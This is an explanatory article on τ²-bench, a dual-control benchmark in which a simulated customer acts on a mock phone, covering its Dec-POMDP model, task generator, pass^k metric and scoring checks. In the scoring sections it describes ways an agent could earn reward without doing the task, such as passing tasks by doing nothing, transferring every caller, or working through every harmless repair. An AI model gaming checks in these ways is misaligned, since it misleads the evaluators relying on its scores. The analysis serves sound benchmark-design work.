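# Dual-control agent benchmarks, in which the simulated user also acts on the shared environment

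## What a dual-control benchmark tests

A dual-control benchmark tests a conversational AI agent in an environment that both the agent and a simulated user can change. The simulated user is a second language model instructed to play the customer. Each has its own tools, which are functions it can call to read or alter the environment, and some of the actions that the tasks require are available only to the user. The best-known example, from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), is the help desk of an invented telephone company.

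In one published call, a simulated customer named John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The agent looks up his number and finds an active account. The company's records don't show the cause, which is that the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card has come loose. The agent has no function that can access the phone, so it asks whether airplane mode is on and whether any signal bars show. The customer calls a status function on his mock phone. The output includes both faults, but the agent can't see it, and the customer mentions only airplane mode and the missing bars. The agent tells him to turn airplane mode off, but the phone still has no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back. The signal returns, and a program confirms that the phone's service status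 is "connected".

### The single-control design of τ-bench

Most tests of customer-service agents are single-control benchmarks, in which only the agent can act on the environment and the user can only talk. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that τ²-bench later extended. The "τ" stands for "tool-agent-user", and τ-bench has two service domains, an online shop and an airline.

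Each domain has a database that the agent can read and write only through its tools. In the retail domain, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the data. A domain policy sets out the agent's rules and procedures. The tools enforce some of these rules, for instance by returning an error when the agent enters a payment method that the customer does not have. The agent must apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. A language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. This simulated user sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

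In one retail task, the instruction tells the simulated user to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. The agent must discover this conflict, calculate the savings ($54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange), report both amounts and carry out the return.

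A program compares the final database with the annotated correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the two amounts. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the conversation went. This works only if each instruction permits a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote instructions after trial runs until they found no remaining ambiguity. They concede that a reward of 1 does not guarantee good conduct. For example, an agent could pass after issuing Mei Davis's return without first asking her to confirm it, which the policy forbids. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a report that some original τ-bench tasks required no database change and had no check on the reply, so an agent that did nothing passed them.

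The failures on a single-control benchmark show what it can detect. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested. In 55%, the agent had filled in a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it had chosen the wrong kind of action, usually because it misread the policy, and in 19% it had dealt with only part of a compound request. These are failures to reason, follow rules and keep track of what the customer asked for. No category covers a customer who misunderstood an instruction or pressed the wrong button, because the simulated customer could not act on the environment. Newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still pair an assistant that calls tools with a simulated customer that only talks.

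### What changes when the customer holds tools

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the agent has 13 tools for things like customer records, phone lines and roaming permissions. The simulated user has 30 tools, of which half read the state of a mock phone and half change it. Barres and colleagues model this setup as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several actors share one world and one reward but see different parts of the state.

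The agent has to rely on what the customer reports to diagnose a problem. The John Smith call took an extra round of questions because the customer left out half of what the phone displayed. To complete a repair, the agent must persuade the customer to carry out a step and explain that step clearly. Some repairs require both parties to act. A traveller's phone connects abroad only if the agent has enabled roaming on the line and the phone's own settings allow it, and neither party can directly see the settings the other controls.

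Barres and colleagues deliberately made the two roles unequal. A simulated user that could plan a repair with its 30 tools would have no reason to call support, so they instruct it to use a tool only when the agent asks for that step. The tools return the kind of plain read-out that a phone's screen would show, and the agent has to diagnose the problem. τ²-bench measures only the agent's performance, including how well it copes with a partner who makes mistakes, whereas most tests of cooperation between AI systems score the team.

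In the strict sense, a benchmark is dual-control only if the agent and the user both have tools that act on a shared environment, and some of the necessary actions are available only to the user. A benchmark whose customers only talk while the agent makes every change is single-control, however demanding those customers are. This is true even when what a customer says determines what ends up in the database, as when Mei Davis states her preference.

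By this definition, only one of τ²-bench's three domains, telecom, is dual-control. Barres and colleagues took the other two, retail and airline, from τ-bench with corrections, and the user has no tools in either. Yang and Shi say that only telecom is dual-control in the strict sense and that airline and retail customers act through the conversation, but their abstract calls τ²-bench as a whole "the dual-control benchmark". Similarly, *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents for conversations of this kind, introduces τ²-bench as a test of dual-control scenarios before it names telecom as the part where both sides call tools.

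The loose usage matters when someone quotes a single score pooled over all tasks. The standard set has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks, and in the retail and airline tasks, about 59% of the total, the customer can only talk. A model could improve its pooled score considerably without getting better at guiding a user, so evidence about dual control has to come from the telecom scores alone.

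### Reliability and pass^k

Conversations about the same task usually differ because the simulated user words its complaint differently or mentions a different detail first, so an agent that solved the task once may fail the next time. A company that handles thousands of identical complaints needs to know how often that happens. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

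The estimate comes from a fixed number of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these choices, C(c,k) contain only successes, so the estimate for the task is

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k).

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 4 runs of a task, the formula gives pass^1 = 3/4 = 0.75, the ordinary success rate. There are six ways to choose two of the four runs, and three of them avoid the failed run, so pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5. The only way to choose four runs includes the failure, so pass^4 = 0. Squaring the success rate would give 0.56 for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average in small samples. The formula avoids this bias because every choice of k runs is itself a fair sample of k attempts.

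Programming benchmarks commonly use a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On the same four runs, pass@2 equals 1 because any two include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can run a test suite and keep whichever solution works, but a caller with a dead phone gets only one conversation. Barres and colleagues at one point describe pass^k as the fraction of k runs that succeed, but that fraction would not fall systematically as k grows. Their reported curves do fall, so the definition in τ-bench is the one to use.

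Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, it also shows whether an agent's successes are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 0.5, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^4 of about 0.06, although both succeed in half of all conversations. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%, a drop whose steepness Yao and colleagues stress. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled a good share of the tasks quite dependably and been erratic or hopeless on others.

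### Older tasks with an instructor and a follower

Researchers studied one party instructing and another acting long before language models could play either part. In the HCRC Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations first described in 1991, two people each have a map that the other cannot see. The instruction giver's map shows a route, and the follower has to draw it on a map where about half the landmarks differ. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) used a language model to annotate what each speaker took some 13,000 expressions in the 128 dialogues to refer to. Outright misunderstandings were rare, but they did occur when the giver's map showed a landmark twice and the follower's only once. The follower would say yes to "the parked van" and mean a different van. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated household,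 pairing a Commander, who knows the chore and can look up where things are, with a Follower, who alone can handle objects. It collected over 3,000 sessions between people, with a program judging success from the final state of the house. Two of the three tests built on these sessions put the AI in the Follower's place, whereas a support agent has to give the instructions. In the third, software plays both roles, and *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports a success rate of nearly 0% for an early attempt with a simple rule-based Commander. In the GIVE-2 challenge, software instructed people playing a treasure hunt in a 3D world. *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues) gives success rates from 3% to 47% for seven text-generating systems over 1,825 games in 2010. Those systems had a complete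 model of the world and did not have to find out from the player what was wrong.

The closest forerunner is *Applying POMDPs to Dialog Systems in the Troubleshooting Domain* (Williams, 2007), which describes a telephone system that talks a simulated user through restoring a DSL connection. The system could fix some faults, such as a crash in the upstream network, but only the user could fix others, such as a router without power or a mistyped username. Several faults could occur together. This was dual control, though not under that name, but the simulated user chose among 12 actions on the equipment and 11 kinds of utterance using probability tables, partly estimated from real support calls. Williams's purpose was to show that one method of planning under uncertainty beat a hand-written script. At the same rate of speech-recognition errors, the planning method completed 96% of dialogues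 and the script completed 78%.

τ²-bench turned this kind of problem into a common test for general-purpose language models. The customer converses in free text and calls functions on a mock phone whose state constrains what it can truthfully report. The agent works under a written policy. A generator combines small faults into a large supply of tasks that a program can check. Barres and colleagues also ran the same telecom problems with the agent holding every tool, so that a failure to solve the problem could be separated from a failure to guide the customer.

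### Coordination and intent

A dual-control benchmark can show how much worse an agent performs when it has to work through another party, but only by comparing results on the same tasks with and without that requirement. In the first experiments, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks and 34% of telecom tasks, but the two domains differ in their policies and the length of their solutions as well as in who holds the tools.

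It is less clear what user tools reveal about intent recovery, which means finding out what the user wants, including limits and conditions the user has not stated. John Smith says what he wants in his first sentence, and the agent then has to diagnose his phone. Mei Davis, who has no tools, has more complicated wishes, including a ranking of two options that matters only once the policy rules out having both. Some telecom customers do have limits of their own. One will accept a 2 GB data top-up but refuses to change plans, and the general instructions tell the simulated user to disclose information gradually, as the agent asks for it. An agent that never asks may propose a repair that works technically but that the customer does not want. The telecom tasks may measure intent recovery or mostly fault diagnosis, depending on how often such limits matter in the scenarios and in what the final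 checks reward.

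## How control and observation are divided between agent and user

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the company's customer records and the customer's phone are separate databases. The agent's tools mostly work on the records and the customer's tools mostly work on the phone, but some actions on one side affect the other. Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

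### The components of the model

The Dec-POMDP extends two simpler models. In a Markov decision process, one decision-maker sees the whole state of a world and chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker sees only part of the state. A Dec-POMDP adds more decision-makers. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard definition, in which the next state and the reward depend on everyone's actions, but each actor chooses using only its own observations.

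Barres and colleagues write their version as

(S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M), where i is either the agent or the user.

The messages M and the instructions U are additions to the standard list.

| Component | Contents | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Both databases and a log of all events | The line is active, the phone is in airplane mode, and the log contains the customer's complaint |
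| Actions, A_i | A player's tool calls and messages | The agent looks up a customer; the customer switches airplane mode |
| Observations, O_i | The output of a player's own tool call, or a message from the other player | The customer reads that airplane mode is now off |
| Transitions, T | The new state and the observation that follow an action | Enabling roaming changes the record of the customer's line |
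| Reward, R | A number from 0 to 1, computed from the state | The phone's database shows that mobile data works again |
| Messages, M | All texts that the players can send each other | The agent asks whether airplane mode is on |
| Instructions, U | The user's scenario and the agent's domain policy | John Smith's complaint; the rule that the agent must identify the customer first |

The state has a further structure:

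S = S_world × S_history, with S_world = S_db,agent × S_db,user.

A world state combines a complete set of company records with a complete set of phone settings, and neither player sees the whole state. The history contains every tool call and message, but each player sees only its own calls and the messages the two exchange.

Only one player acts per turn, either making one tool call or sending one message. Only the player who makes a tool call sees its output. When the user changes a phone setting, the agent sees nothing until the user sends a message, and it can't tell how many checks the user ran between two messages.

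Barres and colleagues define the transition function T so that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, whereas the standard definition gives a probability for each possible next state. The mock phone therefore responds consistently, so any difference between two runs of the same task comes from the language models playing the agent and the customer.

### Who holds which tools

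The agent has seven tools that read the company's records and six that change them. It can find a customer by phone number, customer ID, or name and date of birth, and look up line and device details. The changes it can make include sending a payment request, lifting a suspension, adding data to a line, moving the customer to another plan and enabling roaming. The database has only four customers, nine lines and five plans, so finding the right record is a small part of the work.

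The agent's policy document lists 28 of the customer's 30 tools as functions of the phone, 14 that read and 14 that write. The reading functions show information such as the status bar, the state of the SIM card, each app's permissions and the result of a speed test. The writing functions include switching mobile data on or off, disconnecting a VPN, resetting the carrier settings and restarting the phone. The other two tools are evidently those the billing rules mention, for checking a payment request and paying it.

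Sierra, the company that developed τ²-bench, writes in its 2025 announcement of the benchmark that agents must reason about the user's abilities. In the telecom domain, the agent learns most of what the customer can check and change from the policy document, which describes the phone's functions. The agent can't call those functions itself, and it doesn't know the phone's current state.

The announcement also states that the agent can observe or query the configuration on which the user's answers depend, but the agent has no such access to the phone's settings. The company's record of John Smith's phone contains the model, serial number and activation date, but the agent can learn only from the customer whether airplane mode is on and whether the SIM card is working.

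In telecom, the agent and the user each keep the same tools throughout the conversation, but in other designs they can gain tools along the way. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, includes a later banking domain in which the agent searches a collection of documents for some of the tools it needs. The agent can then unlock a tool for its own use or give it to the customer, so it must also decide who should act.

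### Actions that affect the other side

The agent and the customer must coordinate some repairs because the two databases are not independent. Roaming, for example, works only if it is enabled both in the company's settings for the line and on the customer's phone.

Suppose roaming is off both on the customer's line and on their phone. The agent reads the line record and enables roaming, which the policy allows at no charge. The phone still has no data because its own roaming switch is off. If the customer turns on the phone's switch first, the phone still has no data because the line doesn't allow roaming. In each case the first correct step produces no visible improvement. An agent that judged each step by whether the customer's problem went away could wrongly conclude that the step was a mistake and undo it.

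If only the line setting is off, the agent's tool call is enough to let the phone connect. The phone's state changes without any action by the customer, who finds out by checking it again.

An overdue bill involves more exchanges, and here the customer's action changes the company's records. Under the policy, the repair of a line suspended for non-payment goes as follows:

1. The agent confirms in its records that the bill is overdue and sends a payment request, which changes the bill's status to "awaiting payment".
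2. The customer checks the request on the phone and pays it, which changes the bill's status to "paid".
3. The agent checks the new status in its own records and lifts the suspension.
4. The customer restarts the phone, and service returns.

The agent can verify the payment because the bill is in the company's database. It can't verify the restart this way, so it has to ask the customer whether the signal is back. The agent must therefore know who has to act next and which results it can check without asking.

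### The airplane-mode call, step by step

The published John Smith call shows how much the players' knowledge can differ during a conversation. In the table below, "nothing new" means the player received no new information about the problem at that step.

| Step | True state of the phone | What the customer sees | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reports "No Service" | Airplane mode on, SIM loose | Nothing yet beyond the complaint in his scenario | Calls and mobile data don't work |
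| The agent asks who he is and looks up his number | Unchanged | Nothing new | The account is active and has three lines |
| At the agent's request, the customer checks the network status | Unchanged | Airplane mode on, SIM invalid, no signal | Nothing new |
| The customer answers | Unchanged | Nothing new | Airplane mode is on and no signal bars show |
| At the agent's request, the customer turns off airplane mode | Airplane mode off, SIM loose | Airplane mode off, no signal | Nothing new |
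| The customer answers | Unchanged | Nothing new | Airplane mode is off but the signal hasn't returned |
| At the agent's request, the customer checks the SIM card | Unchanged | SIM invalid or not recognised | Nothing new |
| The customer answers | Unchanged | Nothing new | The phone doesn't recognise the SIM |
| At the agent's request, the customer removes and reinserts the card | Both faults repaired | Full signal and a 5G connection | Nothing new |
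| The customer answers | Unchanged | Nothing new | The signal is back |

At the start of John Smith's call, neither he nor the agent knows what is wrong. His scenario contains the complaint but not its causes, which are in the phone's database and stay hidden until he runs a check. The agent has to decide which check he should run, and if it chooses the wrong one, neither of them learns the cause. In Mei Davis's retail task, by contrast, the simulated user has her preferences in her instructions from the beginning, and the agent has to get her to state them.

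Even the customer never sees the true state directly. The program that sets up the task loosens the SIM card, but the phone shows only that the card is invalid or not recognised. The policy gives the agent instructions for the SIM statuses "Missing", "Locked" and "Active", but not for "invalid". It mentions a badly seated card as one of the most common SIM problems, and the agent has to connect the "invalid" status to that problem.

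After the customer turns off airplane mode, the phone still shows no signal. From the missing signal alone, the agent can't tell whether the customer didn't follow the instruction, the diagnosis was wrong, or there is a second fault. The customer replies that airplane mode is now off, which rules out the first possibility if the agent trusts him. The agent then moves on to the SIM card.

The agent also has to rely on the user's report at the end of the call, because it cannot check the phone's signal itself. The scoring program reads the phone's database directly, so the agent would not earn the reward if the user mistakenly reported success.

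### The same task without a user

Barres and colleagues also publish a run of this task in no-user mode. The agent receives a written ticket with the complaint, the customer's name and number, and the condition for success. It has the phone's tools as well as its own, and Barres and colleagues reword the policy so that instructions to ask the user for an action become instructions to perform it.

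The agent makes eight tool calls and sends no messages to a customer. It finds the customer's record, reads two line records (the first belongs to a different number on the same account) and looks up the phone. It then checks the network status, turns off airplane mode, checks the SIM card and reseats it. In the default-mode call, the agent makes one tool call, the customer makes four, and they exchange 14 messages.

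The same four calls on the phone appear in the same order in both runs, so the two agents carried out essentially the same repair. But the default-mode agent had to put each step into words and wait for an answer.

Even with a complete report from the customer, the default-mode agent might have asked its extra question, since the no-user agent saw the SIM fault in its first reading of the phone and still ran a separate SIM check before acting. The customer's omission did leave the default-mode agent with less information when it chose its next step, and it could have investigated something else, such as the line or the carrier settings.

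### A user who can act but not solve the problem

The customer has more than twice as many tools as the agent, including all those needed to repair John Smith's phone. A capable language model plays the customer. In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 filled this role in every run and was also one of the models tested as the agent. If the customer diagnosed and repaired the phone alone, the final check would pass and the agent would get the credit.

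Barres and colleagues use the term "complexity asymmetry" for the imbalance between agent and customer that should prevent this. It comes partly from their tools. The agent's tools return structured records with identifiers that the agent can use in further calls, while the customer's tools return only plain phone read-outs. The customer also has no access to the company's records and doesn't receive the troubleshooting guide in the agent's policy.

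The rest of the asymmetry comes from instructing the simulated user to use tools only when asked, and one at a time. When John Smith, the simulated user, sees that airplane mode is on, he therefore asks what to do next, whereas many real callers would turn it off. The phone's software would let him turn it off too, so this part of the asymmetry depends on whether the model playing him follows its instructions.

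Having the simulated user wait for each instruction makes results easier to interpret because evaluators can trace the repair steps to the agent's requests. It also removes some of the difficulty of working with people. A real customer may restart the phone while the agent is still diagnosing it, or change three settings before calling and mention only one. An agent that does well in the benchmark may not be able to handle a customer who acts independently.

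The functions also simplify the customer's actions. According to Sierra's announcement, an agent that tells a user to turn on data roaming must make sure the user can find the setting. On the mock phone, a single function call changes the setting, so the simulated user can misunderstand which function the agent wants but doesn't have to search through menus. The telecom domain therefore tests whether the agent requests the right action clearly enough for the customer to select it, which is only part of explaining a repair to someone with a real phone.

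### A partner or part of the environment

Dec-POMDPs are very hard to solve in general. A single decision-maker in a POMDP can summarise all its observations as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and plan from that. With two actors, each is also uncertain about what the other has seen and believes. Bernstein and colleagues explain that finding the best plan for two or more actors over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, so the computing time may grow doubly exponentially.

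τ²-bench poses a narrower problem. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines the general one as finding a joint policy, meaning a strategy for every actor, that reaches a given total reward. In τ²-bench, the customer's strategy is whatever the chosen language model does with its instructions, and only the agent's strategy is under test. From the agent's side, the customer can then count as part of the environment. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes τ²-bench in this way, as a POMDP with one decision-maker. The customer's goal is part of the hidden state, and the customer's reply is part of how the environment responds to the agent. A different simulated user could therefore change the scores even if the phone, the records and the tools stayed the same.

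Communication also reduces the difficulty in principle. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), when actors can communicate directly, exchanging their observations is sufficient for optimal control. If John Smith had copied out everything his phone displayed after every check, the agent would have known as much about the phone as if it had read the displays itself. The coordination problem in τ²-bench arises largely because he reports selectively, in his own words, and looks only where the agent directs him.

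### What the model leaves out

In the standard Dec-POMDP, all actors choose their actions at the same time. τ²-bench lets only one player act per turn, which Yang and Shi describe as "half-duplex". The customer can't interrupt a long explanation, the agent can't change the line while the customer restarts the phone, and neither player has to decide how long to wait for the other. Testing these situations would require an asynchronous design.

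The model also has no separate reward for the user. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a Dec-POMDP as the special case of a partially observable stochastic game in which all actors have the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that this restricts the model to cooperative behaviour. Barres and colleagues nevertheless say that their framework can also be competitive, and give negotiating a subscription as an example. A simulated user can follow an instruction to bargain, but representing a customer who gains from a lower price while the company loses would require separate reward functions.

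A similar problem arises in technical support when the customer wants something that the policy forbids. If a line is suspended because its contract has ended, the policy requires the agent to transfer the customer to a human instead of restoring the line. The reward measures only whether the agent handled the case correctly, not what the outcome was worth to the customer, who still has no service.

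Barres and colleagues' formulation puts the customer's wishes in the instructions U, but the reward depends only on the state S. A customer who refuses to change plans therefore affects the score only if the refusal changes the conversation or the databases in a way the task's checks detect. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives the user's goal its own term, separate from the user simulator. This lets a designer distinguish what the customer wants from how the customer behaves, although the checking program must still test whether the agent met the goal.

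Finally, the state has no variable for what the customer believes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) offers one way to include this, with a model in which each actor holds beliefs about the physical environment and about the other actors, including their abilities, preferences and beliefs. A support agent built on this model could estimate the probability that a customer thinks "restart the phone" means turning the screen off and on, and decide whether to explain the step more fully.

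An agent in τ²-bench may form its own estimate of what the customer has understood, but the benchmark doesn't record the customer's understanding, so it can't score the estimate. A scenario can describe the customer as inexperienced, but this description is fixed, and no part of the state tracks whether an explanation has made anything clearer. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that τ²-bench does not explicitly model the gap between expert and novice, which requires the expert to understand the user's mental model and adapt the explanation to it.

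## How tasks are generated and how success is scored

For the telecom domain of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues prepared a limited set of small faults, each with its repair, and a program combined them into 2,285 tasks. In the retail and airline domains, people had to write and correct each task separately.

### How the program builds a task

The building block is the atomic subtask, which is one fault together with three sets of function calls:

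t = (initialization calls, solution calls, assertion calls).

Initialization calls create the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode. Solution calls repair it and must be tools that the agent or the customer has. Assertion calls test the final state, for example whether the phone's service status is "connected". Initialization and assertion calls don't have to be tools, so the program can loosen a SIM card or read the phone's true state directly.

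Faults that exclude each other, or that are alternatives, belong to the same group. There are 15 groups, and they serve three complaints: no service, mobile data that is slow or fails, and trouble with picture messages. According to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's public code, the program works as follows:

1. It goes through every combination that takes either one fault or none from each group.
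2. It discards combinations that don't fit the complaint. A picture-message task, for instance, must include at least one picture-message fault.
3. It sorts the chosen faults by name and joins their calls into a single sequence.
4. It starts a working phone and account, enters the customer's name, number and location, and runs the initialization calls.
5. It inspects the broken state, lists the tool calls that will repair it, and marks each one as the agent's or the customer's.
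6. It adds the customer's scenario, the ticket for no-user mode and, in two out of three tasks, a short description of the customer's character.
7. It tests the finished task in a fresh copy of the environment.

The number of tasks grows quickly because the choices multiply. If m groups contain n₁, n₂, …, n_m faults, the first step produces

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_m + 1)

combinations, where each added 1 stands for leaving that group out. Three groups with one, two and three faults would give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, including the empty one. A fourth group with two faults would triple the total to 72.

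### What the verification proves

In the last step, the program confirms that the phone works before any faults are added, creates the faults and replays the solution calls. The final state must satisfy every assertion. Barres and colleagues also require that the problem persist until all the solution calls have run. This prevents a task from including a fault that the agent could ignore. It also prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing, as could happen in the original τ-bench.

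Replaying a solution shows that a task can be solved, but the customer may be able to reach the same final state by another route. The proof is therefore narrower than Barres and colleagues' phrase "provably correct" suggests. They also don't say how many partial repairs the program tries. A solution with five calls has five stopping points before the end (including the start), but 31 incomplete subsets of calls, so testing only the stopping points could miss a shortcut that skips an early call.

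Verification also uses the same mock phone and tools as the task. If a tool wrongly accepts an action that its documentation forbids, the replay accepts it too. The program can therefore guarantee only that a task is consistent with the simulation, so people have to check that the simulation is sensible. Barres and colleagues did this by hand, revising the tools, policy and faults together after language models had drafted much of the material.

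A language model also wrote the agent's policy, a set of troubleshooting procedures, from the finished tasks and their solutions. The policy therefore covers the kinds of fault that the generator creates. A telecom task mostly tests whether an agent can apply the policy through another person, and is a weak test of how the agent would handle a fault that the policy does not cover.

### John Smith's task as a specification

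John Smith's call comes from a task whose identifier lists two faults, "airplane_mode_on" and "unseat_sim_card". Three initialization calls enter his name and number, turn on airplane mode and loosen the SIM card. The expected solution is two calls, toggle_airplane_mode and reseat_sim_card, both made by the customer. The only assertion is that the service status is "connected".

The verification rules require the following results:

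| Stage | Airplane mode | SIM card | "Connected" assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh phone | Off | Seated | Passes |
| After the initialization calls | On | Loose | Fails |
| After toggle_airplane_mode | Off | Loose | Fails |
| After reseat_sim_card | Off | Seated | Passes |

In the scenario, the simulated user is told to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal, which is nearly the same condition that the assertion checks.

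The solution uses none of the agent's tools, so an agent that skipped the required account lookup would earn the same reward. The assertion also doesn't depend on the order of the repairs, so reseating the SIM card first would be equally acceptable. However, the customer must avoid toggling airplane mode a second time, because that would turn it back on.

### The size and difficulty of the tasks

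Running all 2,285 tasks is expensive, so Barres and colleagues selected 114, balanced across complaints and number of faults. The table gives the range of faults in this sample and the number of actions the repairs require.

| Complaint | Tasks in the sample | Faults per task | Mean number of actions | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2–5 | 2.31 | 1–8 |
| Mobile data | 36 | 2–7 | 4.31 | 2–8 |
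| Picture messages | 49 | 2–9 | 6.00 | 2–12 |

Picture-message tasks are the longest because sending a picture requires both service and mobile data, so the agent may have to clear faults in those before it reaches the problem the customer called about. All ten tasks with eight or nine faults are picture-message tasks. Of the 114 tasks overall, 72 have two to four faults.

The number of faults is only a rough guide to the number of actions. Restoring a line after an unpaid bill takes several tool calls by both the agent and the customer, while reseating a SIM card takes one. Some no-service tasks require a single action, even though every task in the sample has at least two faults. This is probably because the agent cannot fix one of the faults, so the only correct action is to transfer the customer to a human.

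The mix of tasks is a design choice and doesn't reflect how often real customers have these problems. Models succeed less often as the number of required actions rises, so the same agents would score higher on a sample with more two-fault tasks. A telecom score of 50% therefore means that an agent solved half the tasks in this mix, and it can't be used to estimate how many of a telephone company's callers the agent would help.

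### Five kinds of check

Barres and colleagues allow each task to use any of five checks:

| Check | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | Whether the final database matches the correct one | The shop's records show the right return |
| Communication check | Whether the agent gave the customer the required information | The agent reports both of Mei Davis's savings |
| Status assertion | Whether the final state meets a stated condition | The phone is connected |
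| Natural-language assertion | Whether the conversation fits a written description | The agent diagnosed the cause of the problem |
| Action matching | Whether each solution call occurs somewhere in the conversation | The customer reseated the SIM card |

The database and communication checks come from τ-bench. Barres and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that telecom uses only assertion functions. The expected calls remain in each task's specification, but they don't affect the result.

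Status assertions suit repairs because several sequences of actions can fix a phone. Action matching would reject a valid repair that was missing from the reference solution. It could also accept a failed repair. If John Smith reseated his SIM card but toggled airplane mode twice, both expected calls would occur, but his phone would still have no signal.

Status assertions check only the conditions that someone thought to include. The database check used for retail compares everything, so it also catches changes the customer never requested. In telecom, an agent could repair a phone, make an unwanted change to the account, and still pass if no assertion covered that change.

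### Cases that the agent should not repair

Assertions are no longer the only check in the current release. In their October 2026 study, which used version 1.0.1, Yang and Shi report that 7 of their 50 telecom tasks also checked the actions taken. The probable reason, according to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, is that the generator has no repair for some faults, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN. If a task contains even one such fault, the expected solution becomes a transfer to a human, and the program adds an action check to the assertions. The guide counts 32 such tasks.

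These tasks need the extra check because a correct transfer doesn't fix the phone, so the phone's state alone doesn't show whether the agent passed the customer to the right person or gave up. The 2025 paper already mentions transfer tasks, so either its description of the scoring omits this exception or the developers added the action check later.

An agent can still pass the check by transferring a caller for the wrong reason. If all seven tasks in Yang and Shi's sample are of this kind, an agent that transferred every caller immediately could score up to 14% without diagnosing anything.

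The Inspect Evals documentation for its version of the benchmark gives a stricter rule, under which a telecom task succeeds only if all tool calls are correct and the final state is right. If the software applies this rule to every task, the effect appears to be small. The documentation reports 93.9% for GPT-5 (standard error 2.3 points), while the benchmark's own leaderboard reports 95.8%. The leaderboard figure averages four attempts per task and the Inspect Evals figure uses one, so this gap could easily be chance.

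### Credit for the agent and credit for the user

Sierra says that success depends on both participants working together, but the reward counts as the agent's score. This is fair if the agent worked out each step and the customer only carried it out, as in the published John Smith call, where both repairs followed a specific request from the agent.

The same final state could come about in other ways. John Smith might solve part of the problem alone by noticing that airplane mode is on and turning it off before the agent asks. Or the agent might say only "see if there's a problem with your SIM", and the language model playing the customer might make up for this vague instruction by picking the reseating function because its name sounds right. In both cases the phone ends up connected and the agent earns full marks.

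An agent can also succeed by taking the customer through every harmless repair in the guide, such as reseating the SIM card and restarting the phone, until the signal comes back. It would deserve credit for guiding the customer through the steps, but not for diagnosing the fault.

The main safeguard against unearned success is the instruction that the simulated user should use tools only on request, but the scoring program doesn't test whether the user obeyed it. Action matching wouldn't detect violations either, because it checks whether the user made the call but not whether a request came first.

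The conversation log contains enough information for a better test of whether the agent or the customer deserves credit for a repair. For each customer action that removed a fault, an evaluator could read the agent's preceding messages. The agent would get credit if it had asked for that action in terms that fit only one function, and the customer would get credit for acting before any request. Ambiguous requests would need a judgement, perhaps supported by rerunning the conversation from that point with a different model as the customer. If an instruction works with only one simulated user, that user probably made a lucky guess.

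Assigning blame for a failed task also takes care, because the simulated user may have caused the failure. An agent can fail because the user carries out a correct instruction wrongly, and some user errors leave no way to recover. It can also fail because it accepts the user's mistaken report that everything is working. In that case, the agent often shares the responsibility, since it could have asked the user to check the signal again.

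### Effort, confusion and broken rules

An agent earns the same reward for repairing a phone whether the call takes 14 messages or 60. It loses nothing by asking the customer to run the same check three times, or by explaining a step so badly that the customer needs several attempts. A long call is penalized only if it reaches the cut-off. According to Inspect Evals, the leaderboard's limit is 100 messages, while Yang and Shi set theirs at 200 steps.

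Unnecessary actions matter more under dual control than when the agent does all the work. An unnecessary database query makes the customer wait a moment, but an unnecessary restart takes several minutes, and a real customer might lose patience and hang up before trying the repair that would have worked.

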